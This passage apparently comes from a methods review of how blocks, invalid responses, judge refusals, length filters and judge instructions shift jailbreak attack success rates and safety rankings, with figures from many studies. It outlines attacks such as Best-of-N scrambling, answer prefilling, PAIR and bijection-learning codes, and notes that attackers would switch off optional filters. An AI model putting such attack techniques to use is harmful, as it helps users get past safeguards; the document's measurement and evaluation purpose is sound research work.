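GPT-5.6-Sol's provider blocked 93 of the 480 requests, and 103 of the model's responses counted as successful attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) was 21.5% over all requests and 26.6% over the 387 that were not blocked. Zhu and colleagues use the lower figure as their main result and report the higher one as a check.

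Both figures depend on the filter as well as the model. The filter probably blocked the requests that looked most dangerous, and the model might have refused those more or less often than the rest. If the filter affected nothing else, the model's own rate could be anywhere from 21.5% to 40.8%. Narrowing that range would require testing the model without the filter, because resending blocked requests would mostly test the filter again.

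Whether to count a block also depends on who can disable the filter. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) switched off Gemini's optional safety filter in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* because an attacker would do the same. Counting blocks by a filter that any user can disable would overstate protection against a determined attacker.

A block doesn't show that the system detected harm, either. In *EnigmaForge*, the provider's filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, but counting blocks as wrong answers would lower its average score to about 0.02 at most. In a safety test, a filter this broad would produce an ASR near zero, but it would also stop many legitimate users.

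### Incoherent text labelled "invalid"

Incoherent text is neither harmful help nor a deliberate refusal. Counting it as a refusal gives the correct share of requests that produced harmful help, but hides why the other requests did not. Dropping it gives the share of usable responses that were harmful, which can rise just because the model wrote more incoherent text. Trying again may produce a usable answer, but rarely under greedy decoding.

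The main judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) labels a response "confused" if the model failed to understand or decipher the request and gave no harmful content. Such responses do not count as harmful, and the separate label lets readers distinguish them from refusals if the study reports the number of each.

Atil and colleagues used a judge that could also label a response invalid, but they reported only the share of unsafe responses. Every rate in their table for the 200 HarmBench requests is a multiple of 0.5%, which implies that invalid responses stayed in the denominator and lowered the unsafe rate just as refusals did.

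Some of the results are hard to interpret without knowing the share of invalid responses. When the researchers rewrote requests as logical formulas, Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate was 80% in English but 12% in Swahili. The model may have refused more often in Swahili, or it may have written more nonsense. If half the Swahili responses were invalid, dropping them would double the rate to 24%.

Atil and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at unsafe rates could obscure some findings when invalid responses are common. They left invalid responses out because each would have to be checked individually to determine whether it was unsafe. But when they trained a classifier to filter responses, they counted invalid ones as unsafe because they were also undesirable. The same response could therefore lower the unsafe rate in one part of the study and be used as an example of unsafe text in another.

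### Judges that refuse or reply unreadably

A judge can refuse to score a response because the response is harmful. Counting that as a refusal by the tested model records some of the worst answers as safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) encountered such judge refusals in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, when they attacked Vicuna-7B with and without various safeguards. Their prompted judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and none of those 240 was a refusal by the tested model. A second judge scored all 240 and labelled 167 harmful.

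The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) over 300 attempts against each set-up, using the strongest attack. One safeguard sends altered copies of the prompt to the model and takes a vote. The other is a guard model that screens prompts and responses.

| Safeguard | Unscored responses counted as harmless | Scored by the second judge | Unscored responses counted as harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
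| None | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| Vote over altered copies | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Guard model | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Counting the unscored responses as harmless would have lowered the ASR by 8 points without a safeguard. It would not have changed the ASR with the guard model, which let so little through that the judge left no responses unscored. The guard model's measured benefit would therefore have fallen from 71 points to 63.

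Dropping the unscored responses would have given about 73% for the unprotected model, close to the second judge's 74%. The two figures are close because unscored responses were harmful about as often as scored ones, which the researchers could not have known beforehand. The second judge's labels were also imperfect. For the strongest attack, a human annotator agreed with it on 77% of the responses that the first judge had declined to score.

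Missing verdicts can be concentrated in a few categories even when their overall share is small. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini refused to score about 1.1% of the content. Among items that researchers found by searching, the share was about 4.8% for nudity and zero or nearly zero for gambling. Assigning all the missing items to either label changed the main rates by at most 3 points, so the overall results were fairly secure, but according to the paper, its figures for the most affected categories are underestimates.

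Missing verdicts can also change which requests enter a test. Zhou and colleagues used a judge to check whether translated requests had kept their harmful intent, and excluded most of those without a verdict. The judge returned an empty reply for 117 of 2,205 versions, and 105 of these concerned chemical or biological harm. Only 3 of the 17 requests on these subjects reached the analysis. The study therefore provides little evidence about such requests, even though its handling of Gemini's blanks caused no problem.

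Asking the judge again is safer than rerunning the tested model, because the saved response stays the same. If the judge keeps refusing, a second judge can score the response, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. *JudgeSense* points out that dropping a judge's refusals also complicates comparisons between judges, since each is then tested on a different set of responses.

*BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that detect harmful text, counts a block by the judge's provider as a "harmful" verdict because the provider has reported a judgement about the content. The paper excludes written refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable ones from its rates, marks each affected rate with an asterisk, and reports how many replies it excluded and why.

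The code for *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats any unusable judge reply as a safety failure, but none of its 72,620 judged outputs had one. Reporting that count of zero shows readers that the rule didn't affect the results.

### The filters in Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Researchers can also remove responses from the count of successes after the judge has flagged them. Hughes and colleagues did this in December 2024 for the Best-of-N attack, which sends scrambled copies of a request until one succeeds. A single false positive could end the search early, so they filtered out four kinds of response that their GPT-4o judge often mislabelled.

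| False positive | Filter |
|---|---|
| Response restates the request | Reject if it differs from the request by eight words or fewer |
| Response is too short to contain useful detail | Reject if it has 50 words or fewer |
| Response is in another language, such as Filipino | Same length filter, since these responses were almost always short |
| Model tries to decipher the altered request instead of answering it | Reject if it contains certain phrases typical of such attempts |

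A rejected response counted as a failed try, and the attack continued. The length filter also removes empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a judge prompted with JailbreakBench's instructions gave such responses an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it had been told to treat them as harmless.

But some harmful answers, such as a threatening text message or the address of a website selling stolen data, need far fewer than 50 words. Even the eight-word filter could miss an answer that corrects one line of a malicious program included in the request, although this was unlikely in this study because its requests contained no such material. Missing a short answer also matters less in Best-of-N than in most tests, because a later try may produce a longer one. In a test with one response per request,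 the same filter would count the short answer as a failure, with no later try to change the result.

The researchers also checked every flagged output by hand. They reclassified false positives as failures but did not resume the search for those requests, so the reported rates may be slightly too low. They say this is why the ASR for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levels off at high numbers of tries.

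JudgeZoo, the collection of judges released with *AdversariaLLM* in 2025, includes the filter as a "false-positive filter", separate from the prompted and fine-tuned judges. Other researchers can therefore use it, but its inclusion doesn't show how many do.

Other studies set their own length rules. The secondary judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* counts any response under 50 characters as a refusal. According to the paper, this threshold was not validated. If a model answered the biscuit request with "Use a towel", Best-of-N would count it as a failed try, the 50-character rule would count it as a refusal, and the 20-character filter in *Minionese* would exclude it from the denominator.

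## Whether the choices change rankings or only levels

Measured harmfulness can support a claim about a level, such as "model A gives harmful help on 17% of requests", or a comparison, such as "model A is less safe than model B". Processing choices can move a level by tens of points but may not change the comparison, because an error that adds five points to both models' scores leaves the gap between them the same. Many users of an attack success rate (ASR) need only the comparison, for example to choose between two models or to check whether a new defence helps.

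### When errors cancel

Suppose the measured ASR is the true rate plus an error *e*, in percentage points. For models A and B,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (e_A - e_B)$$

The measured gap between two models is correct only if the errors in their scores are equal. The models' order reverses if the difference between the errors is larger than the true gap and opposite in sign. A three-point difference therefore hardly matters between models 30 points apart, but can reverse the order of models two points apart.

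If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it can still shift their measured harmfulness by different numbers of percentage points. Under the earlier formula for judge errors, the models stay in the right order but the gap between them shrinks.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still rank them wrongly or misstate the gap between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully half the time, with a judge that labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

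### Different quantities and bad measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a harmful goal drawn from some population of goals. They argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

They illustrate incoherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. That comparison would be unfair even with perfect patient records. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response is the same kind of mistake.

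Post-processing can violate either condition. Dropping blank responses changes the quantity being measured from the share of all requests that drew harmful help to the share of requests with a usable response that did. Truncating or mistranslating responses leaves the intended quantity the same but makes its measurement less accurate. Human labels can help correct a bad measurement, but two studies that report different quantities need to be recalculated under one definition. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this is often impossible unless the researchers logged their data in great detail.

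The choice of requests can also make a comparison invalid, even with a perfect judge. One study reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, on requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. A high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence that the models were especially unsafe there.

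Using the same procedure for every model can still make a comparison unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that giving every child the same intelligence test is unfair if some of them don't speak its language. A fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different tools to measure it. Similarly, a 512-token limit can make a comparison unfair when models write at different lengths. If the judge reads only English well, back-translating only the Welsh answers may be fairer than treating every language alike.

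### Two Claude models in opposite orders

Chouldechova and colleagues take their most striking example of a ranking reversal from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). The example concerns two old models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is useful only to illustrate a measurement problem. The attack supplies the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. The paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) over requests as measured by two judges, a prompted GPT-4 and a rule-based judge that matches keywords.

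The table shows the results for different combinations of system instructions, user message and supplied opening.

| Parts of the prompt supplied | Haiku, prompted judge | Sonnet, prompted judge | Haiku, keyword matching | Sonnet, keyword matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System, user and opening | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| User and opening | 90% | 54% | 72% | 54% |
| System and opening | 100% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
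| Opening only | 64% | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Opening only, ten attempts | 98% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

With only the opening supplied, Haiku looks 28 points less safe than Sonnet under the prompted judge and 16 points safer under keyword matching. The two judges give Sonnet nearly the same score, so almost all of the change comes from Haiku. For at least 40% of requests, the prompted judge counted Haiku's response as a success while keyword matching found a refusal phrase in it. Haiku may have added warnings to harmful answers, or the prompted judge may have been too lenient. The paper doesn't provide human labels that would show which ranking was right.

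The reversal is also limited to one form of the attack. Haiku has the higher ASR under both judges in two of the other forms, and in the remaining one both models have an ASR of 100% under the prompted judge. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 requests. With a sample that small, a difference between 24% and 40% could be due to chance, but Haiku's 40-point drop is too large to be.

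### A comparison that survived a change of judge

Zhou and colleagues found a much more stable effect in the pilot for their study of mixed-language requests. When they replaced one prompted judge with another, the share of Gemini's responses labelled unsafe rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of putting the harmful task in the foreign language fell only from 11.5 points to 9.9. The effect can exceed the 6.4% share because it counts a request as unsafe if either of two responses was, while the share counts each response separately.

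The judges may have required different amounts of practical detail before calling a response unsafe, but the pilot doesn't establish why they disagreed. The second judge flagged 147 of the 152 responses that the first flagged, plus another 266. This overlap helps keep the comparison stable but doesn't guarantee it. The estimated effect stayed about the same because the additional flags were spread fairly evenly between the versions of the requests. If most of them had been on responses to one version, the estimate would have changed considerably.

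In the main study, switching judges changed the four main differences in unsafe rates by at most 1.1 percentage points. That is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the levels barely changed either. Based on the published counts, the judges flagged about 6.9% and 8.5% of Gemini's responses. The judges may also have made the same errors. When people checked 185 responses from the main study, they agreed with only 14 of the 20 that one judge had flagged as unsafe and 14 of the 21 that the other had flagged.

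Changing the judge can change whether an effect is statistically significant even when its estimated size barely changes. Switching which part was in Spanish changed refusals by 5.3 points for Gemini under the first judge and 5.9 under the second, and by 5.3 points for DeepSeek under both. After correction for multiple tests, both effects were statistically significant only under the second judge.

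Changing how responses were counted had a larger effect than changing the judge. In the pilot, Zhou and colleagues compared requests whose two versions had equal numbers of translated parts with requests whose versions did not. When a request counted as unsafe if either of its two responses was unsafe, the difference between versions was 13.2 points in the unequal group and zero in the equal group. When only the first response counted, the difference was 5.7 points in the unequal group and 7.9 in the equal group. The groups were small, with 53 and 38 requests respectively, but both calculations used the same judge and saved responses.

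The overlap between judges also nearly disappeared for a very safe model, GPT-5.4-mini. Of about 2,700 responses, one judge flagged 5 and the other flagged 19, but they flagged only one response in common. A ranking of several very safe models could therefore depend almost entirely on which judge the researchers used.

The Claude and Gemini results differ largely because the researchers compared different things. Haiku and Sonnet probably phrased their answers differently, and keyword matching depends on phrasing. Zhou and colleagues compared one model's responses to two versions of the same request, using two judges prompted with the same instructions. Errors are more likely to cancel when the responses are similar and the judges apply the same criteria.

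### Rankings of several models

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much a judge's instructions alone affect a ranking. Six models each responded once to each of 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. Some had the judge assess each claim separately, others had it assess the response as a whole, and some gave it the role of a safety expert. The table shows the ASR under three of the 12 sets.

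| Judge's instructions | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each claim, expert role | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Whole response, expert role | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Whole response, no role | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The six models rank in the same order in the first and last rows, even though DeepSeek's ASR nearly triples. In the middle row, Sonnet and GLM-5 swap places. The gaps between models also change. Kimi is 0.7 points worse than GPT-4.1 in the first row and 12.3 points worse in the last, so a reader could conclude either that the two are about equally safe or that GPT-4.1 is far safer.

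Across all 12 sets of instructions, the average Kendall's tau between model rankings was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Six models form 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions disagreed on average about the order of less than one pair. DeepSeek was consistently the least safe and MiniMax almost always the safest, while the models in the middle sometimes changed places. Copyright requests were the most sensitive to the instructions, with a swing of 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which instructions were most accurate.

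Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the requests from five benchmarks and scored each saved response with all five benchmarks' judging procedures. The ForbiddenQuestions procedure flagged 97.4% of responses to its own requests, while the other four flagged between about 12% and 45% of the same responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions procedure from the rankings because a judge that flags nearly everything leaves almost no differences to rank.

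In the remaining combinations, Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusal training had been undone were always among the four least safe. But one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. Some of that movement came from the requests, since the combinations varied both the requests and the judging procedure. Changing the judging procedure moved unsafe rates more than changing the requests did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

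Agreement about rankings also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks' model rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Many privacy requests were ambiguous, such as questions about how data breaches expose personal information, and the judges disagreed about whether an explanation was harmful.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark with text and images, also found that the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same under all four ways of combining its judges. Using one judge instead of another raised the average ASR of 12 models from 24.0% to 33.1% on one part of the test. Some models moved by up to two positions when the researchers removed judges from the models' own families, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that the choice affects only the scale and not the order.

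Averaging over many attacks can also make a ranking of models more stable. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, three judges disagreed sharply about which attacks worked best but ranked the three models in the same overall order.

Agreement can be much weaker between whole benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that rank the same ten models on similar tasks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, but they also used different questions. Both measured ability rather than harmfulness.

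*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably an average over four benchmarks would distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be nearly useless or quite reliable.

### Reporting a distribution of attack success rates

One response to this instability is to report results for many configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose this for attacks with adjustable settings. Alongside the best ASR, they would report the mean over all tested configurations and two further measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) describes how far the best result exceeds the mean:

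$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The measure is 0 if every configuration works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one configuration.

They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. For PAIR, which refines prompts, they combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. For bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in it, they combined six levels of encoding with six numbers of teaching examples.

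| Attack | Model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

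On Mistral-7B, bijection learning does better than PAIR on best ASR and union coverage but far worse on mean ASR. The ranking therefore depends on the summary metric, even with the same judge and requests. Maple and colleagues accept that best ASR shows what an attacker with the right settings can do, but argue that it leaves out how many more requests an attacker can succeed on by trying several settings.

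The mean and the VSM depend on which configurations the researchers include. By the paper's definition, bijection learning's highest setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations with this setting had a mean ASR of 65.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.19 instead of 0.80. Adding configurations that never work makes an attack look more sensitive without changing how well its good configurations perform.

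Union coverage rises with the number of configurations, much as best-of-K rises with the number of responses. The six unencoded configurations covered 95% of requests on Mistral-7B, so the other 30 added only five points. Repeating a single configuration 36 times would show how much of the coverage comes from extra tries, but Maple and colleagues don't report that baseline. False positives also accumulate. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 30% of requests over 36 configurations. The actual rate was probably lower on some outputs, since several configurations scored zero on all 100 requests.

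Maple and colleagues varied the attacks, but researchers could report the lowest, highest and mean ASR across several post-processing choices in the same way. Union coverage would make less sense for post-processing, since an attacker can try 36 versions of an attack, but a response doesn't become harmful just because a judge flagged it after one of 36 ways of processing it.

### How errors compound or cancel

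Processing choices that each seem minor can together reverse a ranking. The figures in this table are invented. They assume that model A writes long introductions, that model B often writes vague text that a lenient judge mistakes for harmful help, and that the effects of the choices add up.

| Processing (invented figures) | ASR of A | ASR of B | A minus B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate measurement | 30% | 20% | +10 |
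| Short judge input limit | 18% | 16% | +2 |
| Lenient judge | 32% | 30% | +2 |
| Short limit and lenient judge | 20% | 26% | −6 |
| Translator that adds harmful detail | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Short limit and that translator | 30% | 20% | +10 |

The short limit and the lenient judge each reduce the gap by eight points without changing the order. Together they reduce it by 16 points, so B wrongly appears less safe than A. But the two errors partly cancel in A's own level, which is closer to the truth than with the short limit alone.

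With the short limit and the faulty translator, the errors cancel and both levels are correct. Fixing only the translator would then make the results less accurate, with A at 18% and B at 16%. Real effects seldom simply add, because cutting a response also removes text that the translator might have embellished. Testing the input limit and the judge separately would therefore not show whether the two together reverse the order of A and B.

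## Recording the choices and testing their effect

Readers can take a processing choice into account only if the researchers disclose it, and measuring its effect requires the researchers to have kept the raw outputs.

### What developers and testers disclose

Developers report safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult requests without the safeguards used around the deployed model. It adds that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, datasets and graders (its term for judges) change over time. Its scores for older models may also differ from those OpenAI published at launch, because they may come from later versions of those models.

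Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration. Even a leading developer's checks can miss a set-up error, and readers learned of this one only because OpenAI keeps a public change log.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and is for approved users. Each section identifies the configuration tested. This matters because an attack success rate for Mythos would not describe what most users could get from Fable. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' results or public leaderboards, so comparisons with them can mix different set-ups.

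Independent testers had to make a similar choice about an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which handed some blocked questions to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the replacement answers in its scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. These benchmarks measured ability, but safety testers could also publish results under both rules. On one benchmark of long tasks, the switch to the other model appeared in a separate log event and not in the response, so a tester who saved only the response would not have known which model wrote it.

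Academic studies can be harder to reconstruct. Beyer and colleagues found that some do not specify how they judged responses. Others test on only part of a benchmark, sometimes as few as 40 requests, and often explain the selection poorly or not at all. Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem, but the thesis behind their study does not fully specify which responses each judge received, and they don't claim to have all the records they recommend that others keep.

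### What to save and publish

The first step is to save every raw output, including control markers, together with the exact input. Some chat templates insert the current date into the prompt, so the same script can send a different prompt the next day. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox therefore stores all tokens sent to the model, the responses, and each judge's scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping failed calls, retries, judge replies that the software couldn't interpret, and the scores that made an attack stop or select a particular response. Without those scores, nobody can tell how the first judge influenced which outputs the attack produced.

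The second step is to freeze and publish the processing code, including the part that extracts the judge's ratings and applies the threshold. Researchers who use a hosted model as a judge can't freeze the model, because the provider may change or withdraw it. They can, however, record its dated version and save its replies.

The list of records from Nguyen and colleagues omits the judge input limit and whether the judge receives the reasoning trace. The table includes both, and pairs each choice with a count that helps readers see whether that choice could have affected the result.

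| Choice | What to state | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Generation limit | Maximum number of tokens | Responses that reached it, by model and attack |
| Judge input limit | Maximum length, in tokens or characters | Responses that exceeded it |
| Reasoning trace | Whether the judge receives it | Outputs with a trace but no final answer |
| Translation and deciphering | Software, version and order of steps | Responses that the software changed or failed to process |
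| Exclusions and retries | Rules for blanks, blocks and missing verdicts | Cases under each rule |
| Judge | Version, instructions and threshold | Errors in each direction in a human-checked sample |

Some of these counts can settle a question immediately. For example, if no response reached the generation limit, the limit can't have affected the ASR.

### Testing one change

The third step is to score the same saved outputs under different settings. Suppose a researcher scores 100 responses, each to a different request, with and without one cleaning step. The judge gives these labels.

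| | Harmful with the step | Harmless with the step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful without the step | 26 | 4 |
| Harmless without the step | 12 | 58 |

The step raises the ASR from 30% to 38%. It changes 16 labels, 12 to harmful and 4 to harmless, so half of the changes cancel out.

McNemar's test uses only the responses whose labels changed. If the step had no tendency to push labels in either direction, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance that 16 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

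$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{16}{12}+\binom{16}{13}+\binom{16}{14}+\binom{16}{15}+\binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}} = \frac{5034}{65536} \approx 0.077$$

This p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that the step tends to raise the ASR is suggestive but weak. The p-value depends on how many labels changed in each direction, not just on the net rise. If 8 labels had changed to harmful and none to harmless, the ASR would have risen by the same 8 points, but the p-value would have been 0.008. With 200 responses and the same proportions (24 changes to harmful and 8 to harmless), the p-value would have been 0.007.

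Readers cannot run this test if a researcher publishes only the two percentages. They could compare 30 out of 100 with 38 out of 100 as if these came from separate samples, but that gives a p-value of about 0.23 because it ignores that most responses kept their label. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the outcome for each request.

If the judge always gives the same text the same label, the rise of 8 points in these 100 responses is certain. The p-value concerns whether the step would tend to have a similar effect on other requests of the same kind. If the judge's labels vary, the researcher should also score one version twice. The test doesn't show which labels are correct.

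### Testing every combination

Researchers can test combinations of processing steps with multiverse analysis, a method Steegen et al. (2016) proposed in psychology. They list the reasonable options for each step, create a data set for every combination, and run the same analysis on all of them. The results show how much the conclusion depends on arbitrary choices and which choices affect it most.

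Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on two published studies of whether the effect of fertility during the menstrual cycle on women's religiosity depends on whether they are single. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, which women counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took alternatives to these choices from the same researchers' other papers where possible. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's.

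The first study had reported a significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions produced one. In the second study, 88 of the 210 did. Much of the variation in the second study came from how the researchers classified women who chose the answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe either group. A clearer question on the questionnaire would have reduced the 120 versions to 40.

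Steegen et al. also point out that choosing an analysis before collecting the data prevents researchers from picking the most favourable result, but the conclusion still depends on one combination of choices. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) makes the same argument for machine learning and proposes reporting results for all reasonable training settings.

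A safety test could use this grid:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Cut point for the judged text | 512 tokens, 2,048 tokens, no cut | 3 |
| Reasoning trace | Remove, include | 2 |
| Translation | Judge the original, judge an English translation | 2 |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier, WildGuard, a prompted judge | 3 |

The grid produces 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 results from one set of saved outputs, though some may be identical. If all the responses are in English, translation changes nothing and only 18 distinct results remain. If the model also writes no reasoning trace, there are nine. Cutting responses before translation and cutting them after are both defensible, and including both orders would expand the full grid from 36 results to 48.

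To measure the effect of giving the judge the trace, the researcher can compare the 18 pairs of results that differ only in that choice. If the effect is 2 points in some pairs and 20 in others, it depends on another choice, such as the judge. To compare two models, the researcher can calculate the gap between them under all 36 settings. If model A is less safe in every setting, the ranking doesn't depend on any choice in the grid.

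### What a grid can't settle

The share of settings under which one model is less safe than another depends on which settings are included, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. Suppose model A is less safe than model B under 30 of 36 settings (83%), and all six exceptions use the same judge. Dropping that judge would leave A less safe under 24 of 24 settings (100%), although neither model has changed. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* The settings may not be equally likely to be correct, and similar settings tend to produce similar results. Significance tests that treat every result as new data have a related problem. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, a study of brain recordings, warns that researchers could make small effects significant just by adding more options.

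Rohrer and colleagues also warn against combining analyses that answer different questions. In this grid, judging the answer alone measures something different from judging it with the trace, so reporting two grids of 18 results is better than averaging all 36. Averaging across judges can cause the same problem if they define harmful help differently.

Researchers can also disagree about which options are reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams who analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and digital technology, each using a large grid. One found only a small association, while the other found a substantial negative one for girls who used social media. Publishing the saved outputs, or at least the results for every setting, would let readers remove the options they reject.

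Gelman, who also helped write the 2016 paper, now joins Rohrer and Hullman in urging researchers not to take the method too seriously. They consider it most useful for criticism and reflection, and warn that hundreds of analyses can create a false sense of certainty. This is a good reason to keep the grid for a safety test small and to explain each option.

Human labels are still needed to determine which settings are accurate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling the responses on which judges disagree and a representative sample of the full set. Labelling only disagreements would miss errors that every judge makes, while a random sample alone may contain few of the responses that a processing step affects. The representative sample should cover every attack, model and language. It also provides the precision used to calculate a corrected ASR. Responses to harmless requests can reveal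 a judge that flags almost everything.

### What JudgeZoo standardizes

LLM-QC's *JudgeZoo* collection, released in November 2025, standardizes part of this work. It began with 13 judges from earlier studies, and its documentation listed 14 by May 2026. The developers use the original researchers' code where possible and provide tested reference settings. The software warns users when their set-up differs from the original.

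In the documentation's example, a user requests a judge by name without changing any settings, and the software warns that the original study used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 while the user is running GPT-4o. Even the default settings can therefore differ from those of the original study. The documentation also lists HarmBench's classifier as a version of Gemma 2B, although Beyer and colleagues describe the one they used as Llama 2 13B. The listing is probably a mistake, but it shows why researchers should record the exact model as well as the judge's name.

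JudgeZoo standardizes the judge (*J* in the formula for ASR) much more than the post-processing (*g*). Its documentation describes no steps for cutting, translating or deciphering responses, or for removing reasoning traces. Two researchers could therefore give the same judge different versions of the same response without getting a warning. The judges return a harm score from 0 to 1, so researchers also need to report the threshold they use to calculate an ASR.

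JudgeZoo's documentation does describe one processing rule. Judges that can handle only a single exchange receive the first user message and the model's last reply. Some attacks start with an innocent question and become harmful over several turns, so the judge would compare a harmful reply with an innocent request. It would also miss harmful help in an earlier reply if the model ended with a refusal. Users can avoid this by choosing a single exchange themselves, but then they need to report how they chose it.

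### Objections

The most practical objection to re-scoring is the extra compute, which is small compared with what many attacks use. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG with default settings needs about 256,000 forward passes per request, and the more efficient PAIR may need 60,000. A classifier judge typically needs one or a few passes to label a response, so 36 labels add almost nothing. The objection is stronger when a test sends each request once without a jailbreak, because 36 verdicts from a large prompted judge could take far more compute than generating the response. In that case, the researcher could apply the full grid to a random sample of the responses.

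The cost of human labels is harder to reduce. Checking 100 responses from every combination of 10 attacks and 25 models would require 25,000 labels. Checking 20 from each would require 5,000, but a judge that errs on 5% of responses would show no errors in about a third of the 20-response samples. Researchers can pool similar attacks or models, but they may miss an error specific to one of them. Some of the effort also saves work later. Beyer and colleagues point out that inconsistent set-ups force later researchers to rerun old methods, whereas saved outputs would let them re-score existing responses.

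Publishing those outputs could spread harmful instructions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend preserving what an audit needs while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, and their paper includes the requests but no operational harmful responses. Researchers could publish the processing code and a table of verdicts for every response under each setting, and share the dangerous text only with vetted researchers. The table would be enough to recalculate each ASR and run McNemar's test, but outsiders would need the text to try a new judge or find a translation error.

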